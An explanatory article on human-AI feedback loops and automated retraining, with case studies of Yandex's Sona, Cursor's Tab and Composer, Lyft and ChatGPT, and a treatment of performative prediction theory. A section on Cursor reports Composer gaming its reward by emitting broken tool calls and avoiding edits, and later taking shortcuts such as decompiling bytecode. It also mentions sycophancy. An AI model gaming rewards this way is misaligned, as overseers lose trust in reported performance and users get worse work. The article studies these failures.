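# Human-AI feedback loops and the retraining of AI with little or no human oversight

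## What is a human-AI feedback loop, and what is retraining without oversight?

A human-AI feedback loop is a cycle in which an AI system influences what people do, and what they do becomes training data for the system's next version. Yandex Music, a subscription streaming service, has run one on smart speakers. Its My Vibe stream starts playing without the listener naming an artist, genre or mood. A recommender (software that picks items a person is likely to want) chooses a song, and the listener lets it play, skips it, or occasionally likes it. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes how Sona, a recommender that Yandex tested on this stream, learns from these reactions. Software turns them into training examples, trains Sona on them, and deploys an updated version every ten minutes. A typical skip or like affects the recommender in use within 45 minutes, and 99 in 100 do so within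 an hour.

Yandex also measured the other half of the cycle, the recommender's effect on people. In an A/B test, where some listeners get the new system while others keep the old one, Sona raised total listening time by 6.30% and likes by 11.42%. The recommender therefore changes how people behave, which changes the data used for training. The test doesn't show that anyone's taste changed, because a listener whose taste stayed the same would also press "like" more often when the songs matched it better.

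### Coevolution

Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, proposed studying such loops as a separate field. They define coevolution as "a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other", and describe its core as a feedback loop in which people's choices produce data, the data train the recommender, and the recommender affects the next choices. Coevolution is the change that builds up in both people and algorithms as the loop repeats. Co-author Ricardo Baeza-Yates cautions in Northeastern University's *The interaction between humans and artificial intelligence demands a new field* (2024) that the discussion is not about biological evolution.

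They use "recommender" broadly to include navigation apps, online shops and chatbots. A separate footnote covers chatbots, because developers train them partly on people's feedback, and the retrained chatbot then influences the feedback people give next.

Technology and society have always changed each other, and librarians and television adverts also steer people's choices. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that AI recommenders magnify five things: pervasiveness (they are built into many kinds of online platforms), persuasiveness (records of past choices let platforms tailor suggestions closely), traceability (the platform keeps both the suggestion and the response), speed, and complexity (huge numbers of users and products interact). They write that this coevolution is faster than ever "given that AI can be re-trained with little or no human oversight".

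That clause has no citation, and it concerns what AI makes possible, not what any particular platform does. It also groups together little oversight and no oversight, which probably carry different dangers. There is little oversight when an engineer who wrote the tests last year glances at a dashboard each morning, and none when nobody looks at the system. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of what training does and of what happens in a single turn of the loop, called a round.

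### What training changes

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and fixed arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the outputs move closer to some target. The versions of Sona that Yandex compared for size have between 264 million and 659 million weights. Engineers can save all the weights as a checkpoint to test, release or return to later. They can learn very little about how behaviour has changed by reading the weights, so they check a new version mostly by running it.

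Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are first trained to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. The resulting model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. Asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it produces George W. Bush and then drifts to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009.

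Further training turns this into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, people supply example questions with good answers, and the update makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning the model produces answers of its own, something gives each answer a score (the reward signal), and the update favours whatever scored well. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write the direction of the update as

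$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}(q,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $J$ for the average reward that training is meant to raise, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid q)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to question $q$. The term $\hat{A}$ measures how far the answer's score is above or below a baseline, such as the average score of several answers to the same question. Training makes answers that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. The formula is the same whether the score comes from a teacher's grade, a click or another model's guess, so people can leave the loop with hardly any change to the training code.

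People can't score millions of answers, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to do it. Raters compare answers in pairs, and the reward model $r$ learns scores such that the probability of a person preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to answer questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then train the first model further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

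Some recommenders also use reward models. *TAGR* (2026) describes one in a live-stream advertising system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The system serves more than 400 million people a day. The reward model estimates the engagement and commercial value of candidate recommendations. It retrains on the same stream of user behaviour as the recommender whose output it scores, so the two change together.

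### One round, step by step

A round begins when an engineer or a script deploys a checkpoint. Somebody can decide at this point whether to release it to everyone or to a small share of users first.

The next step is influence, which *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli et al., 2026) represents in a simulation by a single number, the adoption rate $\eta$. A simulated user takes an item from the recommended list with probability $\eta$ and chooses independently of the list with probability $1-\eta$. The rate might be modest in an online shop, but it is close to its maximum on My Vibe, where listeners never pick songs and can only react to them. The only human at this step is the user, who can refuse a suggestion but has no say in how the training software uses the refusal.

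Next, software logs what the system offered and what the person did. Someone has to decide what to leave out. Yandex filters out bots, fraud and very short listening histories. It also drops traffic from models that are only being evaluated, since that traffic "would otherwise close a feedback loop with the training data". The loop through the deployed model is intentional. A person could also read samples of the log before any model trains on it.

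Before a model can learn from a log of people's behaviour, software has to turn the log into labels or rewards. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes two difficulties with this at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Someone may buy a product days after seeing it, so the system has to keep its record of what it showed until the purchase arrives. Items that people ignore also vastly outnumber the ones they act on, so ByteDance trains on only a sample of the ignored items and corrects the resulting predictions afterwards. People can label each example by hand, or they can write a rule once and let software apply it to everything that follows. A rule still contains human judgement, but that judgement dates from when someone wrote the rule.

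People have the least opportunity to intervene during the weight update. Engineers choose settings beforehand, such as how large each change may be, and then computers carry out the update.

A retrained model doesn't have to be released to users. *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (2026), a study of forecasting in cryptocurrency markets, treats retraining and deployment as "different decisions". It used a release gate that compared each newly trained model with the one in service on outcomes that arrived later. Over 48 weeks the gate rejected 414 of 528 proposed replacements, and the forecasts were better than under automatic replacement. Market forecasts can soon be checked against a clear right answer, which user behaviour often doesn't provide. For more general use, Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide for engineers who run machine-learning systems, recommends comparing the new model with the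 current one, checking that it performs consistently across segments of the data (such as customers in different regions), and trying it on live traffic before full release. Software can do all of this alone, or a person can review the results and approve the release.

Each round ends with redeployment of the updated model. ByteDance's models are usually several terabytes, too large to replace whole each time, so the company sends out only the parts that have changed, at intervals of minutes. It also takes a full snapshot once a day to recover from machine failures. A person can also restore a saved checkpoint after a bad round. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the same sequence for a very different product, a coding assistant at the software company Cursor, with a new version as often as every five hours.

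### A scale of human oversight

Existing scales each cover part of this. Google Cloud's scale ranks how much of the machine learning pipeline is automated. At level 0, people do every step by hand and release a new version a couple of times a year. At level 1, software retrains and releases models when something triggers it. At level 2, software also builds and tests changes to the pipeline itself, but the guide still describes the analysis of data and models as manual work.

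Yang and colleagues instead rank training methods by where the training signal comes from, on a scale from L0 to L4. At L0, a person supplies the target for every training example. L1 reuses human judgement through reward models and written criteria, so ordinary RLHF spans L0 and L1. At L2, rewards come mainly from other sources, such as test results or the model's own confidence. At L3, the tasks also arise during learning. At L4, everything adapts together, and people only set the intent and safety constraints and provide independent oversight. Yang and colleagues point out that these levels do not measure reliability or alignment. The scale also does not cover the decision to release a model.

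Taking the lessons and the release together gives a plainer scale:

1. People label the examples, review the trained model and approve its release.
2. User behaviour supplies the labels, but people still review the data and the model and approve each release.
3. Software collects the data, trains and tests. A person sees the test results and approves or refuses.
4. Software releases the model as well. People wrote the tests beforehand, watch the figures afterwards and can step in.
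5. No person stands at any step.

"Little" oversight fits point 4, and "no" oversight fits point 5. Even at point 5, people chose the goal and built the pipeline, but no human judges any particular round.

Sona is hard to place. Yandex's account of the update loop describes filters on the incoming data but mentions no test or approval of the updated weights, which would put single updates somewhere between 4 and 5. Engineering reports tend to leave out routine alarms, though, so the actual oversight may be tighter. Yandex staff also compared the design with the older system on live listeners, but approving a design is different from approving each update. With a release every ten minutes, or 144 a day, people could not realistically approve each one by hand.

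### Schedules, streams and memory

Retraining can follow a schedule. *X-split Argus* (2026) describes a recommender that is fine-tuned every day on the most recent three days of behaviour. Google Cloud lists other triggers: a person's request, new data, a drop in performance, or a marked shift in the data. At ByteDance and in Sona, updating is nearly continuous, so there are no separate retraining runs. Training software reads user actions from a queue as they come in, and the serving machines load new weights every few minutes.

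A chatbot can remember someone's job without being retrained. A memory feature stores notes and adds them to the input, leaving the model's weights unchanged. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes systems that build up memory and skills during use from systems that update their own weights in a training phase, though it notes that some methods also update weights during use. Sona changes in both ways. When a listener skips a song, Sona records the skip in their profile, which the recommender uses to choose later songs for them. The skip also enters the training queue, and training on it changes the weights used for all listeners.

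Updating a model's memory can replace some retraining, but not all of it. *X-split Argus* reports a test in which one checkpoint stayed fixed for several days while the user histories it read were still refreshed. The checkpoint's advantage over the production system still shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. For oversight, the main difference is that a bad weight update reaches every user of the new version, while a bad note in memory affects only one user's results. A release gate that tests only new weights will not catch the bad note.

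Outsiders mostly can't tell how common each arrangement is. Pedreschi and colleagues concede that they have "no information about how often platforms re-train recommenders" on users' choices. They ask for records of what a platform recommended in each round, how people reacted and how retraining used those reactions. Companies have now published the retraining frequency for a handful of systems, but their reports usually give much more detail on how the systems work than on who approves what. *Social Physics* (2026) points out that systems at this scale also often leave outside researchers no untreated group to compare with. Barlacchi and colleagues still had to simulate the loop in 2026. For music, their simulation drew on what 366 Last.fm listeners, the number left after filtering, had played between 2006 and 2008.

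## Who retrains AI on user data today, and what do people still check?

Cursor has given the fullest public account of a fast retraining loop, in which its coding assistant learns from the programmers who use it. The account covers the data the company collects, the tests it runs and two occasions when training went wrong.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab that guesses a programmer's next change. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the guess, or keeps typing to ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, because it runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor. Cursor therefore collects a vast number of accept-or-ignore responses without paying anyone to label data.

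The engineers wanted fewer bad suggestions. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, had used a separate filter for this. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that a small model scored each situation on 11 features, and that Copilot showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. Cursor built the decision into the main model through the reward. In a simplified version of its scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

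$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is better than nothing only when $p$ is above 25%. The reward in actual use is more complicated and also takes account of the suggestion's size. Either way, somebody at Cursor decides how often Tab may be wrong by choosing those numbers, and nobody has to look at any particular suggestion.

The method needs on-policy data, meaning data from the same version of the model that is being trained. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new checkpoint to users to collect data for the next update. Each cycle of release and collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In its account of Tab, Cursor does not mention any test that a checkpoint must pass before release.

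The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes on similar traffic, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and were interrupted less often.

### Composer, every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, so Cursor can't score it by a single key press. Developers mostly train such models in simulated coding environments, but the person giving instructions is harder to simulate than the computer, which is fairly easy. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described training Composer on real users instead.

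Cursor's editor records how people respond to the current checkpoint of its model. Data pipelines condense billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions into reward signals, which are used to adjust all the model's weights. The reward is noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a large batch of interactions. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint through automated tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions. "If the results are good, we deploy the checkpoint", Cursor writes, without specifying whether a person or a script approves each release. The whole process takes about five hours.

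Cursor A/B-tested the method on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency (the wait for a response) fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or error margins. The first two measures also seem similar to the reward used in training. If kept edits and dissatisfied messages feed into that reward, the gains show that training optimized what it rewarded. That is weaker evidence that the code got better, since a programmer can keep an edit for months before finding a bug in it.

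### How Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. Jackson and colleagues give two examples from Composer.

One involved tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to open a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer was penalized for failing a task with valid calls but not for failing one with a broken call. It began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues call this deliberate, but training could produce it without anything like intention. Because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, penalizing valid but failed attempts shifts probability to other outputs, which can include ones that are never penalized. Cursor now counts broken calls as negative examples, but it hasn't explained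 how anyone noticed the problem.

The other was subtler. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so a bad edit could lower the score, but asking a clarifying question instead could not. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalize asking too much, and without a correction the rate of editing falls steeply. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function. In its account, Cursor does not credit the pre-release tests with the discovery. This is unsurprising, since a model's score on set coding tasks can stay flat while it becomes less likely to write code for users.

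Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to sustain. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark reveals the cheating. Real users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack effectively becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

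That last sentence is true, but most of the difficulty is in meeting its "if" condition. In both cases real users were present and the reward still didn't reflect the problem. Cursor's staff had to fix the reward. The argument seems strongest for failures that quickly irritate people. It is much weaker when users enjoy the bad behaviour, as many did with the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025, or can't see it, as with a security hole in code that runs well.

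### What has changed at Cursor since March

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes a model trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase and Composer has to rebuild it. Composer sometimes found shortcuts. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. These tasks had no users to report the problem, but Cursor found the shortcuts with monitoring tools that themselves use AI agents, so bug reports can come from sources other than real users.

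By July, user data was also entering much larger models. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes training the model jointly with SpaceXAI, the AI unit of Elon Musk's SpaceX, on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including users' interactions with code and tools. An old snapshot of Cursor's codebase was accidentally included in the training data, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor has removed the snapshot for future models. The accident affected Grok, not Composer, but CursorBench is also one of Composer's release tests, and a test is much less useful once its material leaks into training. For the next version, Grok 4.6, Cursor had Grok 4.5 regenerate the example answers for fine-tuning and used other model-based checks to filter out bad ones.

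SpaceX has since completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported on 30 November that the product is now called Grok Build. Cursor doesn't mention the five-hour loop in its announcements of Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5, or in *Introducing Grok 4.7*, which emphasises problems that take many hours. The loop may still be running, but longer tasks would slow it. Composer's users typically responded within an hour of an edit, while someone who leaves an agent working all afternoon responds only once, at the end.

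### Songs, videos and taxis

Five hours is slow for a recommender system. Sona's ten-minute updates and ByteDance's updates every few minutes are possible partly because a listener can skip a song seconds after it starts. People at those companies choose the filters, labelling rules and design, then mostly watch aggregate figures.

The ride-hailing company Lyft uses a continually updated system to decide which driver to send to which passenger. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes its 2021 deployment as the first documented case of a ride-matching algorithm that keeps learning from live outcomes by reinforcement learning. The system updates its value estimates (roughly, the expected future benefit of a choice) as matches succeed or fail. Each match also moves a driver across the city, which changes the matches available next, so the algorithm partly creates the conditions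 it learns from.

Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Before the global rollout, they ran switchback experiments, in which the whole market alternates between the old policy and the new one. An ordinary A/B test would work badly because both groups would compete for the same drivers. Lyft reports that the system enabled millions of extra rides and over $30 million in extra revenue a year, and shortened pickup times. The experiments tested the learning method before its release but could not test each set of estimates it would later produce.

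### Whose chats train chatbots, and who reads them?

Chatbot companies have usually put more steps between a user's reaction and the next model. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker named Robinson described two loops. The outer loop gathers user feedback and tests which checkpoint people prefer, and developers use the results to build evaluations and harder training problems. The inner loop trains the model on those problems. User reactions therefore influence what developers work on, but need not change the model's weights directly.

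Companies also train AI on conversations. OpenAI trains on eligible consumer chats unless the user switches off "Improve the model for everyone". Switching it off keeps new chats out of training but doesn't affect earlier ones, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026). Anthropic's consumer terms of August 2025 allowed training on chats unless the user turned off a setting that was on by default. In its 2025 privacy notice for Gemini, Google warned that human reviewers read some conversations. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train on Europeans' exchanges with its assistant unless they objected. Companies often revise these terms, so today's defaults may differ from the 2025 versions.

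Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors rating and criticising ChatGPT's replies to real users, sometimes with the entire conversation in view. Their work includes training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human-like. They don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but the company concedes that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Cornelißen (2026), in *Project Lily*, notes that human rating is a standard part of training language models, but that the programme's size and its use of real chats are new.

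Human oversight of the data therefore reduces users' privacy. A contractor can only notice that ChatGPT is flattering a distressed user by reading what that user wrote. ChatGPT also has more than 900 million users, so hundreds of people can read only a tiny sample of the conversations. And rating replies is different from approving the trained model, which may behave in ways that did not appear in any rated reply.

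Users can rate replies, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined 32 products that ask for feedback and found that the controls were often hard to find and the wording unclear. These ratings probably over-represent people who are unusually pleased, annoyed or persistent. Follow-up messages are far more common than ratings, since anyone who continues a conversation produces them.

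### Learning from the user's next message

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, March 2026) describes a way to train a model on users' messages with no raters and no separate reward model. Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers yes but adds a short explanation, and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. Most chatbots can correct themselves after such a complaint. The method, called self-distillation, trains the model to give the corrected kind of answer before anyone complains.

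Software runs the same model over its original reply twice, once with the conversation as it stood and once with the user's next message added. It then compares the probability of each token in the reply:

$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives the reply's $i$-th token based on the conversation so far and the reply's earlier tokens, and $q_i$ is that token's probability when the model is also given the user's next message. If the complaint lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, then $A_i = \log 0.1 \approx -2.3$, and the update makes that token less likely. The update makes a token more likely if the next message raises its probability. $A_i$ replaces the score above or below a baseline used in ordinary reinforcement learning, but applies to single tokens. When the next message changes the subject, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the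 model learns almost nothing from it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small open models on 14,000 logged conversations. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares answers with those of a reference model, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on that test (37.9% to 46.1%) but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The conversations came from a collection whose makers had kept only the 3% or so of chats that showed signs of feedback. When trained on unfiltered chats instead, Qwen3-8B gained less, and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0% to 13.4%.

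None of these experiments trained a model on real people's reactions to its own answers. The logged replies came from older OpenAI models, so the Qwen models learned from complaints about those models' answers. In the experiments with continuous training, other language models simulated the users. A Qwen3-4B trained this way beat its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. When that user's preference flipped after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its behaviour.

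Such quick adaptation is useful but calls for caution. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the method raises the satisfaction of whoever is talking to the model. If that person wants an evasive or policy-breaking answer, the method can reinforce it, and the researchers warn that the method alone can't tell a benign signal from an adversarial one. With an ordinary reward, engineers write down what counts as success and can fix the rule, as Cursor did, whereas this method uses the model's own interpretation of a user's message as the label. Composer 2.5 uses a related technique that replaces the user's message with a short hint, which Cursor constructs for behaviours it has chosen to change.

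### Where each system stands

On the five-point scale of oversight, 1 means people label the data, review the model and approve its release, and 5 means no person is involved in any step. The placements below are approximate.

| System | Place on the scale | What people do | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Probably 4 | Set the reward | Whether anything tests a checkpoint before release |
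| Composer | 3 or 4 | Write the tests, monitor behaviour, repair the reward | Whether a person approves each release, and whether the loop still runs |
| Sona | Between 4 and 5 | Choose filters, compare designs on live listeners | Whether anyone checks single updates |
| Lyft matching | Probably 4 | Ran experiments before rollout | What checks apply to later updates |
| ChatGPT | 1 for the replies that contractors rate | Read and rate a sample of chats | How much those ratings count beside other user signals |
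| Self-distillation from chats | None yet, as a research method | Chose the data and ran the tests | What checks a company would add |

### The case for never freezing a model

In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Behdin and colleagues say they think far more systems should learn continually. They accept that a frozen model is fine for checkers, which a program has provably solved. But most deployed systems can't be perfect, because the world is more complicated than anything they can represent. They argue that if such a system still receives a usable reward after release, its best version never stops learning.

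They give four reasons why a frozen model becomes outdated. Its own actions change its surroundings, as when repeated recommendations alter a person's preferences. The surroundings also change on their own, as when the seasons change or a machine wears. The people in charge may want something new, for instance because a regulator has changed the rules. Situations also arise that never occurred in training. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a frozen controller failed as friction built up, while one that kept learning maintained its performance.

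Engineers usually wait until a model's performance falls below some threshold and then retrain it. Behdin and colleagues object that users get a worsening system in the meantime, and that the repair depends on people recognising when and how to make it. They also argue that being able to test a frozen model thoroughly does not necessarily make it safer, because the tested conditions may no longer hold, and the model can become dangerous even if its weights stay the same.

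Staleness is a good argument against leaving a model alone for a year, but a weaker one for removing human review, because it often builds up slowly enough for someone to check the results. The frozen recommender in *X-split Argus* lost about 0.05 percentage points of its advantage a day, so a five-hour wait for approval would have reduced that advantage by roughly 0.01 points. Lyft has less time when a concert ends and thousands of people want a ride at once.

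Tab's 21% and 28% figures are also less direct evidence for continual learning than Behdin and colleagues suggest, because Cursor compared a new model with the one before it. To isolate the benefit of continual learning, Cursor would have to freeze a copy of the new model and measure how far it fell behind a version that kept learning.

The main disagreement is probably about the reward. Behdin and colleagues restrict their claim to signals that "can be trusted", and give click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates as examples. Companies can measure these reliably, but Cursor could measure its reward too, and Composer still learned to avoid editing code. Behdin and colleagues recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy that engineers can switch to if the learner goes wrong. But they advise treating checkpoints as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts", which could leave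 engineers without the older versions they need to see what has changed. Losing those versions would matter most for the first of their four reasons, because a recommender that changes people's preferences and then learns from them will appear to be keeping up with its users.

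## Why does automated retraining speed up the loop?

Pedreschi and colleagues partly attribute the new speed of coevolution to retraining with little or no human oversight. More frequent retraining should produce more change, but people are half of the loop and may adapt more slowly than the software. Performative prediction, a branch of machine-learning theory, helps identify when faster retraining matters.

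### A model that changes its own data

Textbook machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologise" performs an apology instead of describing one. A prediction can also bring about what it predicts. If a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

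Perdomo and colleagues write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once a model with weights $\theta$ is in use. Repeated retraining is then the rule

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

The developer releases model $\theta_t$, collects the resulting data $z$, finds the weights with the lowest average loss $\ell$ (a measure of error) on those data, and releases the updated model. A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it already fits the data it produces as well as any model could.

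Whether retraining gets there depends partly on how strongly the data react to the model. The data are $\varepsilon$-sensitive if, for any two models,

$$W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')) \le \varepsilon \,\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

where $W_1$ is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, counting both how much moves and how far. The shape of the loss matters too. A $\gamma$-strongly convex loss is a bowl with a single lowest point and sides that curve upward at a rate of at least $\gamma$. A $\beta$-smooth loss is one whose slope changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit by which the data shift.

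The main theorem chains these together. Changing the weights by one unit shifts the data by at most $\varepsilon$, and shifting the data by one unit moves the best-fitting weights by at most $\beta/\gamma$. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that number is below 1, or equivalently if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

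the distance shrinks every round, and retraining converges to a single stable point. The condition does not mention the calendar. In this theory the strength of people's response decides whether the loop settles, and the retraining frequency decides only how soon.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that their theorem fails if any one of its assumptions is dropped. In one counterexample, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than a half and 0 otherwise, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Such jumps are common in real systems. For example, a doctor who treats every patient above some risk score changes the outcomes abruptly at that score. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the usual assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice". They prove that a developer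 who picks at random among several models can reach a stable mixture however people respond. But the number of releases this takes grows with the number of weights, so the method suits a credit-scoring formula better than a recommender with hundreds of millions of weights. The losses of large neural networks aren't strongly convex either, so the original theorem doesn't apply to Sona or Composer.

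Even when retraining settles on a stable model, a different model might predict better because it would produce data that are easier to predict. Neither model is necessarily good for the people involved.

### Settling down and running away

Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, use an example small enough to work by hand. The model is a single number, its estimate of some average, and the true average is 10 plus $\varepsilon$ times the model's current estimate. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, full retraining gives

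$$\theta_{t+1} = 10 + 0.5\,\theta_t$$

If the estimate starts at 0, retraining moves it to 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and on towards 20. At 20, retraining no longer changes it, because $10 + 0.5 \times 20 = 20$.

The numbers could be minutes spent watching a video, an example from *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026). A platform displays videos with a high predicted watch time more prominently, so people watch them for longer. At the stable point, ten of the twenty minutes come from the video's own appeal and ten from the platform's promotion. The prediction is perfectly accurate, so a dashboard that tracks prediction error would show nothing unusual.

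Each round halves the estimate's distance from 20, and after seven rounds the estimate is within 1% of 20. Seven rounds take 35 hours at Composer's pace of one every five hours, but 21 months at one a quarter.

If the response factor is 1.1 instead of 0.5, the estimate goes to 10, 21, 33.1 and 46.4, and passes 570 by the twentieth round. Real watch time can't exceed the 1,440 minutes in a day, so the response must eventually weaken. Moving the estimate only a tenth of the way to the new best fit each round slows the rise but doesn't stop it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved more generally that once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\gamma/\beta$, gradual training can fail to converge whatever the step sizes.

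Two other measures do help, and one is a penalty on large predictions. In Hardt's analysis, a suitable penalty divides every update by, say, 1.5, which turns a response factor of 1.1 into 0.73. The estimate then settles at 25 minutes, although people watch for 37.5. According to Hardt, the ranking of videos by appeal survives even when the platform's influence is strong, provided it is equally strong for every video. If it's stronger for some videos, the ranking can change.

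Data that the model didn't influence can also stabilize the loop. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) shows that if a fixed share of the data is of this kind, the response factor shrinks by that share. If a fifth of the data comes from people who never see the recommendations, a response factor of 1.1 becomes 0.88 and the loop settles. But these data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Retraining on the latest data tracks slow changes well and does badly with fast, unpredictable ones.

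One advantage of fast loops is that engineers can measure the response factor sooner. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to calculate it. In the first example, the estimate rose by 10 and then by 5, so the factor is 5/10, or 0.5. An engineer retraining every five hours could detect a factor above 1 within ten hours, whereas one retraining quarterly would need six months. The calculation becomes unreliable if people's responsiveness, or the world outside, changes between rounds.

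### When people are slower than the software

The basic theory has no memory. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, people in it react to every model as if it were the first one ever released. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on the old data as well as on the model. In one version, only a fraction $\delta$ of the full response arrives in each round:

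$$d_t = (1-\delta)\,d_{t-1} + \delta\,\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$$

Here $d_t$ is the distribution of data in round $t$. The influence of old models fades gradually. In another version, some groups hear about a new model later than others. For example, one group of loan applicants adapts to the bank's current model while another is still adapting to the previous one.

Brown and colleagues need a stricter condition for convergence, $\varepsilon(1 + \beta/\gamma) < 1$. When $\beta = \gamma$, the limit on $\varepsilon$ falls from 1 to 0.5, because $\varepsilon$ now also bounds how strongly old behaviour carries over, and the two effects add up. Some loops that would settle if people reacted only to the current model fail to settle when old behaviour also carries over. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) covers data that depend on every model released so far. It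 uses a weaker notion of stability, which requires that no single fixed model would have done better on the data that actually appeared.

Slow adaptation also limits how much the loop speeds up when retraining is faster. In the watch-time example with a response factor of 0.5, suppose that each month people close half the distance between what they do now and what the current model would eventually lead them to do. The table shows how long the loop takes, starting from zero, to come within 1% of its stable point.

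| Retraining interval | If people react at once | If people close half the distance each month |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 21 months | About 24 months |
| One month | 7 months | About 16 months |
| Five hours | 35 hours | About 13 months |

Retraining every five hours instead of every quarter means about 440 times as many rounds. The loop runs about 440 times as fast if people react at once, but less than twice as fast if their habits lag. In the second case, even retraining every minute would barely speed it up further. Most real loops probably contain both kinds of response. A listener decides within seconds whether to skip a song, but a taste for a new genre, or a habit of trusting a chatbot's advice, presumably takes longer to form.

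Frequent retraining can even stabilize a feedback loop. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe a traffic app that makes a route slower by predicting a quick trip, because drivers then crowd onto it. Suppose that drivers overreact, so that each extra minute in the prediction eventually shortens the real trip by 1.5 minutes, and that they make half of their remaining adjustment every hour. If the app retrains every three hours, its predictions alternate between too high and too low, and the error grows by about a fifth each time. If it retrains every hour, the error shrinks to a quarter of its size each time.

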